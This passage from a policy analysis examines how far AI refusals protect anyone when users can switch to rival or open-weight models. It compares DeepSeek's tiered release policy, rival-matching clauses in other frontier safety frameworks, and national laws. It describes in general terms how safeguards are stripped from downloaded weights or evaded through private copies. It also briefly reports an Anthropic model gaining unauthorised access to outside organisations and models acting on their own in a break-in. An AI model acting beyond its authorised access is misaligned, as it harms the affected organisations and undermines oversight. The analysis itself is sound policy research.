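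These models still refuse some requests as released, but versions without refusals are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the platform held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face took down one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks. The total doesn't measure how capable the models are or how many people download them, but one good model would be enough for most purposes. Williams and colleagues had doubted that misusers would know about a rival's model and could switch to it easily. These figures make both doubts weaker than they were in 2025, at least for people with some technical skill.

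### Who is missing from the records

A company's misuse reports cover only the people it detected using its own service. An Anthropic study of 832 accounts that had misused Claude found that 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The percentage could therefore be quite different for AI-assisted criminals in general.

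Publication narrows the sample further, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report and says they aren't typical. Reports by other companies help only a little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls the company only one part of the AI world and refers readers to reports by Google and Anthropic, but those companies also monitor their own hosted services.

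When someone runs a downloaded model privately, its developer gets no record of the use, and a victim's own records may not identify the model. Hugging Face had logged thousands of the intruder's actions but could not tell which model was behind them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not connect its models to the intrusion until 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. If a private user had been running the models, the case might have stayed unsolved.

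A provider's logs also don't show who gave up, and those are the people whom refusals stopped. Suppose a provider refuses 1,000 people, of whom 250 rephrase the request and 750 send nothing more about it. Each of the 750 may have lost interest or gone to a different model, and the logs would look the same either way. The share of the 1,000 who switched could therefore be anything from 0 to 75 per cent, and more logs from the same provider would not narrow that range.

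To measure the switching rate, researchers would have to follow people after a refusal. Providers could compare the accounts they refuse, with protection for privacy, and count how many soon make the same request elsewhere. That would miss anyone who runs a private copy of a model. Police could find some of these people by recording every AI model on the devices of people they arrest, along with any refusals in the saved conversations. Their sample would contain only people who committed a crime after being refused and were caught, so it would overstate how often people persist.

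When a provider suddenly tightens its filters on one subject, researchers could also check whether requests on that subject rise at marketplaces such as OpenRouter in the following weeks, compared with requests on other subjects. Most of the people who moved would probably be legitimate users, as Hugging Face was, so the researchers would also need to sort the requests by purpose. They could avoid some of these problems with an experiment in which they give volunteers a harmless task, have the model refuse at random, and watch what the volunteers do next. This would give a reliable estimate of how ordinary people respond, but they are likely to give up sooner than someone set on an attack.

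## Developers' written policies on rivals with weaker safeguards

Developers don't know how many of the people they refuse go to a rival, but several have written down what they will do if a rival offers a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. These clauses appear in their frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 international summit in Seoul.

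METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an American research group, describes the structure these policies share, in which a company names a capability that would pose a severe risk, such as helping novices make a biological weapon, and promises new safeguards once a model has it. A company can make either the capability threshold or the safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

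The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight developers in November 2025. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba. DeepSeek published a framework a year later.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要*, on its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. DeepSeek says in the document that it remains committed to publishing weights.

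DeepSeek's policy treats a hosted service and a download as separate releases that need separate approval. For each, the company asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the weights, so the company must test every model without them before publishing it. This requirement addresses the difference between the website and the downloaded model that DeepSeek found in its own tests of R1.

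For each of the four risks, DeepSeek then separately compares the model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading models that developers offer only through an interface. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, notes that a model's overall ranking does not affect its tier, so a model that is mediocre in general can still land in the strictest tier because of its hacking ability.

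| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis, mitigations, testing without guardrails, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | No release unless a red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; committee approval |

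*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, by the technology reporter 程 (2026), gives the fullest account of the conditions for L2. DeepSeek must apply the mitigations listed in the policy, giving priority to those that still work after release. It must also finish testing the model without guardrails, consider releasing it in stages, and get explicit approval from the company's AI ethics committee. Since DeepSeek tests every open-weight candidate without guardrails, the main additions at L2 are the red-line analysis, the stricter mitigations and the committee's approval.

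DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk it has decided not to cross. It takes them from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), there are five kinds of red line across the four areas, defined by where the model is deployed, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. For an L3 model, DeepSeek has to show that the risk remaining after mitigation is below the red line by some margin, and record that margin internally.

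For each danger, DeepSeek also records its severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording the cumulative contribution could reveal risk that builds up gradually when each release is compared only with the one before. However, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so the policy doesn't specify how much accumulated risk is too much.

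If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can then pause, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

Most of the people who decide work for DeepSeek. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases. Each new model's documentation must confirm that DeepSeek did the assessment, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its analysis of the safety margin, which outsiders would most need to check an L3 decision.

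### How a model can change tier without changing

The boundaries between the tiers depend on other companies' models. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that scores 50 on a hacking test, when the strongest open-weight model scores 45 and the best hosted one scores 70. The model is in L2, so DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval to publish the weights. If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that scores 55, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1, and DeepSeek no longer needs the analysis or the approval.

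GLM-5.3 may already have had this effect. If it is still the strongest open-weight model for hacking, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker model under the L1 rules. Based on Concordia AI's results, that would include V4 Pro 0813. But GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as Mythos at attacking single flaws. Z.AI's decision in August therefore determines how closely DeepSeek has to examine its next model.

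Marginal risk is a sensible reason for DeepSeek to have a lenient tier. But the tiers are based on relative capability and don't account for how hard each model is to misuse. If the stronger model takes some work to unlock, a weaker model that answers everything could still make misuse easier for the tasks it can do. The difference is probably small in practice, because copies of popular open-weight models with their safeguards removed circulate soon after release.

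The policy would work better if every developer of open-weight models followed it. An L1 model is by definition weaker than one already available, so releasing it can't make the best downloadable models more capable. Only L2 and L3 models can do that, and both require a red-line analysis, so open-weight models could improve only as far as the red lines allowed. If only DeepSeek follows the policy, a developer without red lines can release a model that crosses DeepSeek's, and weaker models would then count as L1.

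The tiers also give DeepSeek a reason to prefer low scores in hacking and biology, since low scores leave it free to publish and high ones bring stricter conditions. Developers usually want their models to look close to the frontier, and in April DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro much nearer to it than CAISI's did. Because DeepSeek chooses the tests, outside measurements of the same capabilities would be a useful check on its choice of tier.

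### What the other frameworks allow

The American and British developers mostly address rivals in separate clauses. Companies revise these policies often, and the clauses described here date from 2025 unless a later date is given.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has the most detailed policy on rivals with weaker safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own required safeguards in the same area. To do so, it must judge that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the reduction publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. A High capability is one that could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars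 in damage.

This clause lets OpenAI change only its safeguards. OpenAI rates a model High in biology by how much it helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so competitors' new models don't raise that threshold. OpenAI could still classify a model as dangerous while protecting it less than before.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, on the grounds that they benefit society much less if only some developers adopt them. Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others provide similar protection. This condition is looser, because the company doesn't have to identify a particular rival, announce anything or stay ahead of anyone before relying on it. The wording is close to the theory of weakest-link goods.

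The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a clause similar to OpenAI's. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause does not require it to seek regulation, although regulation is one of the few things that could raise the rival's standard.

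In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. The promise to delay lapses when a rival catches up, so how cautious Anthropic has to be still depends partly on others.

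Meta's definition of danger includes a comparison with existing tools. Its Frontier AI Framework covers catastrophic outcomes that are "net new", meaning people could not bring them about on the same terms with those tools. Meta's strictest category covers models that would uniquely enable such an outcome. If a rival's open-weight model already makes the outcome possible, a Meta model with the same ability would not uniquely enable it. Meta can reach that conclusion in an ordinary assessment, without announcing an exception.

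| Policy | What can move with rivals | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | The tier, and so how much scrutiny a release needs | The red lines, once an analysis is required |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards for a dangerous capability | The definition of the capability; the duty to announce a change |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether the company adopts some measures | The definitions of dangerous capabilities |
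| Anthropic, May 2025 | The safeguards for a dangerous capability | The definition of the capability; the duty to seek regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | How far to match competitors, and whether to delay | The measures Anthropic promises to take by itself |
| Meta, July 2025 | What counts as a new danger | The rule against releasing a model that meets the definition |

Smaller clauses work the same way. One framework from August 2025, hosted by METR (2025), requires strong protection against theft of a model's weights but exempts models weaker than open-weight models already available. The exemption is reasonable because nobody needs to steal a model weaker than one they can download for free. But each time a better open-weight model is released, the requirement stops applying to more closed models.

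### The baseline for gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of standard when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers first trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-resourced misuser might. Even these versions did not reach OpenAI's High threshold, which is a fixed limit.

The researchers then compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models came close to the specially trained gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it.

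OpenAI didn't need its clause about competitors, because the model was below the High threshold, which triggers the stricter safeguards. The comparison with DeepSeek and others only added support for a decision the threshold already allowed. If the model had reached High, that comparison would have mattered far more, and OpenAI would have had to choose between its fixed limit and the argument that the danger already existed elsewhere.

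OpenAI's release of gpt-oss also became part of the next developer's baseline. CAISI later found that gpt-oss was better at hacking than DeepSeek's R1-0528, so a developer using DeepSeek's present method in late 2025 would have compared its models with OpenAI's. OpenAI and DeepSeek could then each cite the other's release, as C and D could in the earlier example of marginal risk.

### Three developers and two rules

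Suppose three developers, X, Y and Z, host equally capable models. Getting dangerous help takes a misuser 100 hours with X, 60 with Y and 40 with Z, so the floor is 40 hours. Z then weakens its safeguards in the hope of winning customers, and getting the same help takes 10 hours. Bad publicity later makes Z restore the 40-hour level.

Under a relative rule, X and Y promise only that their safeguards will be no weaker than those of their least restrictive rival. Under an absolute rule, they promise never to let the work take less than 50 hours. Assume that X and Y weaken their safeguards as far as their rule permits once Z starts taking their customers.

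| Stage | X and Y, relative rule | Floor | X and Y, absolute rule | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 and 60 hours | 40 hours | 100 and 60 hours | 40 hours |
| Z drops to 10 hours | 10 and 10 | 10 | 50 and 50 | 10 |
| Z returns to 40 hours | 10 and 10 | 10 | 50 and 50 | 40 |

Under the relative rule, Z's temporary lapse permanently lowers the minimum standard, and Z's later reversal doesn't raise it again. X and Y can both stay at 10 hours because each matches the other. Either may become stricter, but the rule never requires it, and the first to do so might lose customers to the other.

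OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than its rival would make only a small difference here. X and Y might stop at 11 hours instead of 10. The duty to announce the change could help more, because customers, journalists and governments could then object. None of the 2025 clauses requires a company to restore its safeguards when the rival improves. Adding that requirement would remove much of the problem in the last row, provided that each company based its decision on the rival that had caused the change and not on others that had followed it.

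A relative rule can also raise standards. If companies promised to match the most careful rival on each point, one developer's improvement would oblige the rest to improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* estimates that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent against established standards of risk management, three times the median. The score measures written commitments, not conduct.

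Absolute limits have a weakness too, because the company that sets them can rewrite them. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 shows that even a prominent commitment may last only until the next version. A company's written limit is better described as a promise not to change the limit without saying so publicly.

### The case for matching a rival

The middle row of the table shows the case for relative rules. While Z is at 10 hours, the floor is 10 whatever X and Y do. Their strictness sends customers to Z and, if misusers can switch easily, protects nobody. It may even do harm, because Z gains revenue and influence at the expense of the companies that care most about safety. Strictness also hurts legitimate users, as it did Hugging Face after its break-in.

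The defence is stronger when Z has published its weights. A host can return to 40 hours, but Z can't recall a download, so the improvement in the last row of the table is no longer possible for that model, even if X and Y hold out for it. A policy that lets X and Y relax their safeguards therefore sacrifices little on tasks the downloaded model can do.

But this holds only for those tasks. For abilities that no downloadable model has yet, the first row applies to the three developers again. If a clause let X relax its safeguards on hacking in general because Z's model can attack a known flaw, it would also remove the obstacle to long attacks that Z's model can't complete. DeepSeek reduces this problem by comparing each risk separately, and OpenAI does so by limiting any change to the capability area concerned. Even these categories may be too broad, because hacking covers both single flaws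 and long attacks, and GLM-5.3 lags much further on long attacks.

The defence also depends on each company correctly judging that a rival's model is comparable and poorly protected. Even outside testers disagree about how far GLM-5.3 lags, and the company making the judgement would benefit from relaxing its safeguards. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is therefore useful, though OpenAI decides what counts as rigorous.

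Recent conduct suggests that companies don't always follow their least careful rival. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had paused internal training of a model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to 观察者网. Both did so while capable open-weight models with weak safeguards were freely available. The delays concerned how the companies develop their models more than what the models refuse, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals. They show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay that its rivals don't share.

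### What moves a permissive developer without a law

If strict developers can't raise the minimum level of safeguards across the industry by becoming stricter, the least restrictive developers have to change. Publicity sometimes leads them to do so. The BBC reported on 29 September 2026 that Moonshot AI had begun an internal review after outside findings about its Kimi models. The review is a small step and can't alter the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, but Moonshot AI can apply what it learns to its next model.

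In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly assessed the risks its models posed to public safety but published nothing (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). In 2026 it paid Concordia AI for an assessment, which included unflattering results, and published its own policy about a week after the assessment came out. Alibaba and Tencent have recently said they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of publishing weights. Removing that ability should hold up better after someone downloads a model than training the model to refuse.

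The cause of these changes is unclear. Outside tests had embarrassed several Chinese developers during the year, their models had become capable enough for the tests to matter, and their government was paying attention. A company that sells to businesses also has a commercial reason to look responsible. These pressures work best on developers with a reputation to protect, which probably excludes anyone who strips the refusals from a published model and uploads the result.

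Developers can also take down their voluntary policies. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published its policy, 观察者网 noticed that the document was no longer on the company's website and worked from copies that readers had saved. The news site gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may simply be correcting the text, or it may have reconsidered the policy after developers worried publicly that it would stop releasing weights. The documentation for its next open-weight model should offer a clue, since the policy requires it to confirm that the assessment took place and explain why DeepSeek approved the release.

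## What national laws can do about foreign and downloadable models

A law raises the safeguard floor only if it changes what the least restrictive provider does. For many tasks that provider is a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, so a law's effect depends heavily on whom it reaches. Governments can most easily compel developers in their own territory. They also have some leverage over foreign developers that sell to their residents and over local companies that host foreign models. People running downloaded copies are the hardest to reach, because the authorities usually learn about them only after a crime. Ordinary criminal law already covers hacking and biological weapons, but it relies on fear of punishment, which would hardly deter the people Bostrom worries about most.

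### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't list requests that a model must refuse.

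Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other requirements, but 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) explains that models with systemic risk still have to comply. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) notes that the Act also covers providers outside Europe that supply the European market.

The threshold can miss capable models that developers trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the threshold, by the usual rule of six calculations per active parameter per token. Stanford HAI found that Chinese developers favour efficient designs partly because American export controls limit their supply of chips. The newest Chinese models may well exceed the threshold, but the Commission might have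 to designate the more efficient ones individually.

People who remove a model's refusals mostly escape the duties. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the Commission can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a start-up with turnover below €500 million is therefore €15 million. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw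 or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the Commission has mainly asked for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests to those two companies concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Either way, the requests don't affect the safeguard floor, because both companies are among the stricter developers and the incidents involved models acting on their own.

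The Commission may also lack the staff to examine many foreign models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A developer that clearly excludes the European market can avoid the duties, though under the guidelines those duties may then pass to a European company that builds the model into its own product. That gives companies a reason to check which foreign models they use, but it doesn't affect private users, who can download the files from another country.

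### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that Illinois has also passed a law on these subjects.

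These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its policy quietly. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. But each company still chooses its own safeguards, and a clause that lets it match a less careful rival can be lawful if the company publishes it. AEI considers transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. However, transparency helps raise the minimum level of safeguards across developers only if customers or governments act on what they learn.

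The state laws don't exempt foreign companies, but a foreign start-up may fall below the thresholds, and a state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American business. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a federal bill that would override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models.

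The federal government can already act quickly against an American company that hosts its own models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* how the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, even one inside the United States. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide.

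### Trade powers against Chinese models

As of October 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models from the commercial market (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes using the Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains, which could stop American firms from hosting such models or sending traffic to Chinese services.

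The department has used these powers in two ways. In June 2024 it prohibited the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to users' computers. The decision did not depend on how well the software worked. In January 2025 it prohibited a category of connected-vehicle technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. For AI, the department could similarly prohibit the models of a named developer, such as Moonshot AI, or a category of models. To prohibit a category, it would have to define which models are covered, and a proposal in Just Security would base that definition on test results.

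Both precedents rest on who controls the supplier. Weak safeguards alone would not justify a similar ban, so such a ban would not cover a model from a friendly country or a copy of gpt-oss with its refusals removed. The government would also have to publish its evidence promptly. The essay's writer, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders were indecisive.

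Congress is considering narrower limits. Zhou describes the proposed China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would also cover "derivative models", those adapted or trained from Chinese ones. These measures would protect government systems and might lead contractors to choose other models. They would do little about misuse, since rules on government purchases rarely affect criminals.

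The US government is also trying to limit what permissive developers can build. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced limits on remote access to advanced chips in third countries. A White House official had earlier said that Moonshot AI used chips in Thailand and distilled Kimi K3 from the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. In the minimum formula, such controls lower a permissive provider's capability, c_i, and leave its obstacle, r_i, unchanged. If the controls work, the lag grows and refusals by strict developers protect the public for longer.

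Companies can make distillation harder themselves, though this is another weakest-link problem. Anthropic said in October that its new defences had cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. It urged other American providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers would otherwise move to less protected services.

### China's rules on harmful output

China's government can directly regulate DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot AI, the developers that other governments struggle to reach. Its main rules for chatbots, the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes secession, harms the country's image or undermines social stability. They also forbid false and harmful information and the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity.

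The list mostly covers what people might read and believe. It doesn't mention instructions for cyberattacks or help with pathogens, although the ban on endangering national security could cover both. Safety tests based on Chinese standards have the same emphasis, which is one reason R1 looked so safe in China Unicom's study.

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude development work that does not serve that public. DeepSeek's website therefore has to meet them, but they do not regulate what a downloaded copy of its model does for someone in Brazil. This may partly explain why DeepSeek built strong filters for its own service in 2025 while the published weights had little protection.

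### Whether Beijing will limit open releases

Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights and must so far have found the risk acceptable. Open releases have spread Chinese technology around the world and helped start-ups attract investment and talent. They also suit companies that have too few chips to serve every user themselves. In a July speech, China's leader Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

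Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, both closed and open. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes meetings between the Commerce Ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Three people familiar with the talks described them anonymously. The restrictions might cover only future models or never come into force. Z.AI later published the weights of GLM-5.3, so the talks evidently hadn't produced a general ban by then.

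Chinese legal experts suggested a tiered system in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which gives the proposal some standing, but it is not policy.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will cause a crackdown, because the state already monitors Chinese internet users closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might decide such models are too dangerous to release as they approach Mythos's abilities. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos at exploiting individual flaws.

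Beijing's main motive may be to keep valuable technology at home, but foreign misusers would still lose access to the next model. The floor for the hardest tasks would then depend on whoever published the next most capable weights. That could be an American company. Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, released an open-weight model called Beam in October.

### The Grok case

The clearest test of how quickly regulators can make a permissive hosted service stricter came in late December 2025 and early January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualised pictures. Many other hosted services would have refused these requests.

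Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users. X limited the feature on its network to paying subscribers that week. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January.

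X changed its service within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, before any of the three investigations had reached a decision. The prospect of fines and blocked markets probably helped, but so did the public outcry, and their effects are hard to separate. The fix was also incomplete, since Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in tests later that month.

Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but it said in February that it couldn't investigate how the standalone Grok service created explicit images without consent, because of the way Britain's Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Closing a gap like this takes longer than putting pressure on a company. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate such images took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal, as 高 reports.

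The harm was unusually easy to see because victims could find the pictures on a public network, and anybody could check whether Grok still made them. If a hosted model gave someone useful advice about a pathogen in a private conversation, regulators would have much less evidence.

### Why published weights are different

X could change Grok for every user at once because it controlled the service. No regulator could have brought about the same change in image models people had already downloaded.

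The table shows whom each measure can reach. The American supply-chain ban is only a proposal.

| Measure | Domestic developer | Foreign developer | Company hosting foreign weights | Person running a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for systemic risk | Yes | Yes, if it supplies the EU | Only if it counts as the provider | No |
| California and New York laws | Yes, if large enough | In principle, if large enough | No | No |
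| US supply-chain ban | No | Only by closing off American business | Yes | Hardly |
| China's 2023 measures | Yes, for public services in China | Yes, for public services in China | Yes, for public services in China | No |

In a recall under the AI Act, the Commission could order a developer to take its files down, but the copies on private machines would remain. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Binary* that current governance frameworks are not equipped for this problem.

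To be useful, a law on open weights has to apply before they are published. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models before release. The tiered Chinese proposal would apply at the same stage. DeepSeek's own policy also applies before release, but only DeepSeek enforces it.

### Do domestic rules only move users abroad?

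Stoica's argument that restrictions on American developers won't keep capable models from malicious actors applies to most of these laws. The laws bind the stricter developers first, and users can switch to other models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed worries about Kimi K3, telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, whoever trains them. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other signatories warned the government against broad restrictions on open models, according to an essay in Lawfare. Another essay, in Just Security, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress.

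There is some evidence for this objection. European companies took the June shut-off of Anthropic's models as a warning that a foreign government could cut them off overnight, and 虎嗅网 describes a faster move to Chinese models afterwards. Lower costs also drew them. One company reported that its running costs fell by about 95 per cent when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek V4. The loss of a service drove these ordinary customers away. A duty to test a model, or to refuse a narrow set of requests, would give them less reason to leave. Misusers have more reason to leave when a rule targets exactly what they want, so the objection is stronger for them, at least on tasks that a downloadable model can already do.

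Governments can regulate others besides the developer. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that they should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on AI but says that the firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act.

Such firms matter because most users depend on a host or cloud company to run the largest models. Webster notes that these models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to operate at full capacity. Filters run by hosts can also work well, as DeepSeek's tests of its own service showed. Yet according to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated the models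 it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, and it leaves risk assessment to the customer.

The essay recommends that NIST write testing standards for all models, American or foreign, open or closed. NIST can't make its standards binding, but buyers can write them into contracts. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as voluntary advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. Cloud companies might adopt model standards first because large customers and auditors ask for them, and government purchasing rules could follow.

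Developers can also use their licences to put conditions on hosts. Moonshot AI requires companies that offer Kimi K3 as a service to sign a separate agreement if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million. Nothing public suggests that the agreement covers safeguards, but a similar clause could require hosts to use a tested filter. A government that can bind the developer could make it include such a clause in its licence.

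Rules for hosts can only delay misusers so much, however, because misusers can run their own copy of an open-weight model. Suppose a misuser can get help from a hosted copy in 2 hours, or from a private copy on rented machines in 51. If every host has to add a filter that takes 100 hours to beat, the misuser will rent machines, and the easiest route will take 51 hours instead of 2. A filter that takes 200 hours to beat would add no further delay. To increase the delay, cloud companies would have to find out who is renting large amounts of computing power and for what. That would be intrusive for legitimate customers, and it would not affect a group with its own hardware.

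Hosts, like developers, can also compete across borders. If American hosts have to add filters and a host in another country doesn't, users can still reach the unfiltered copy on the foreign host's website. Blocking traffic to foreign services, as the supply-chain proposal would allow, would make this less convenient for casual users. People willing to disguise their location could still get through, and the foreign host would answer only to its own government.

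## International agreements, and how other fields raised their lowest standard

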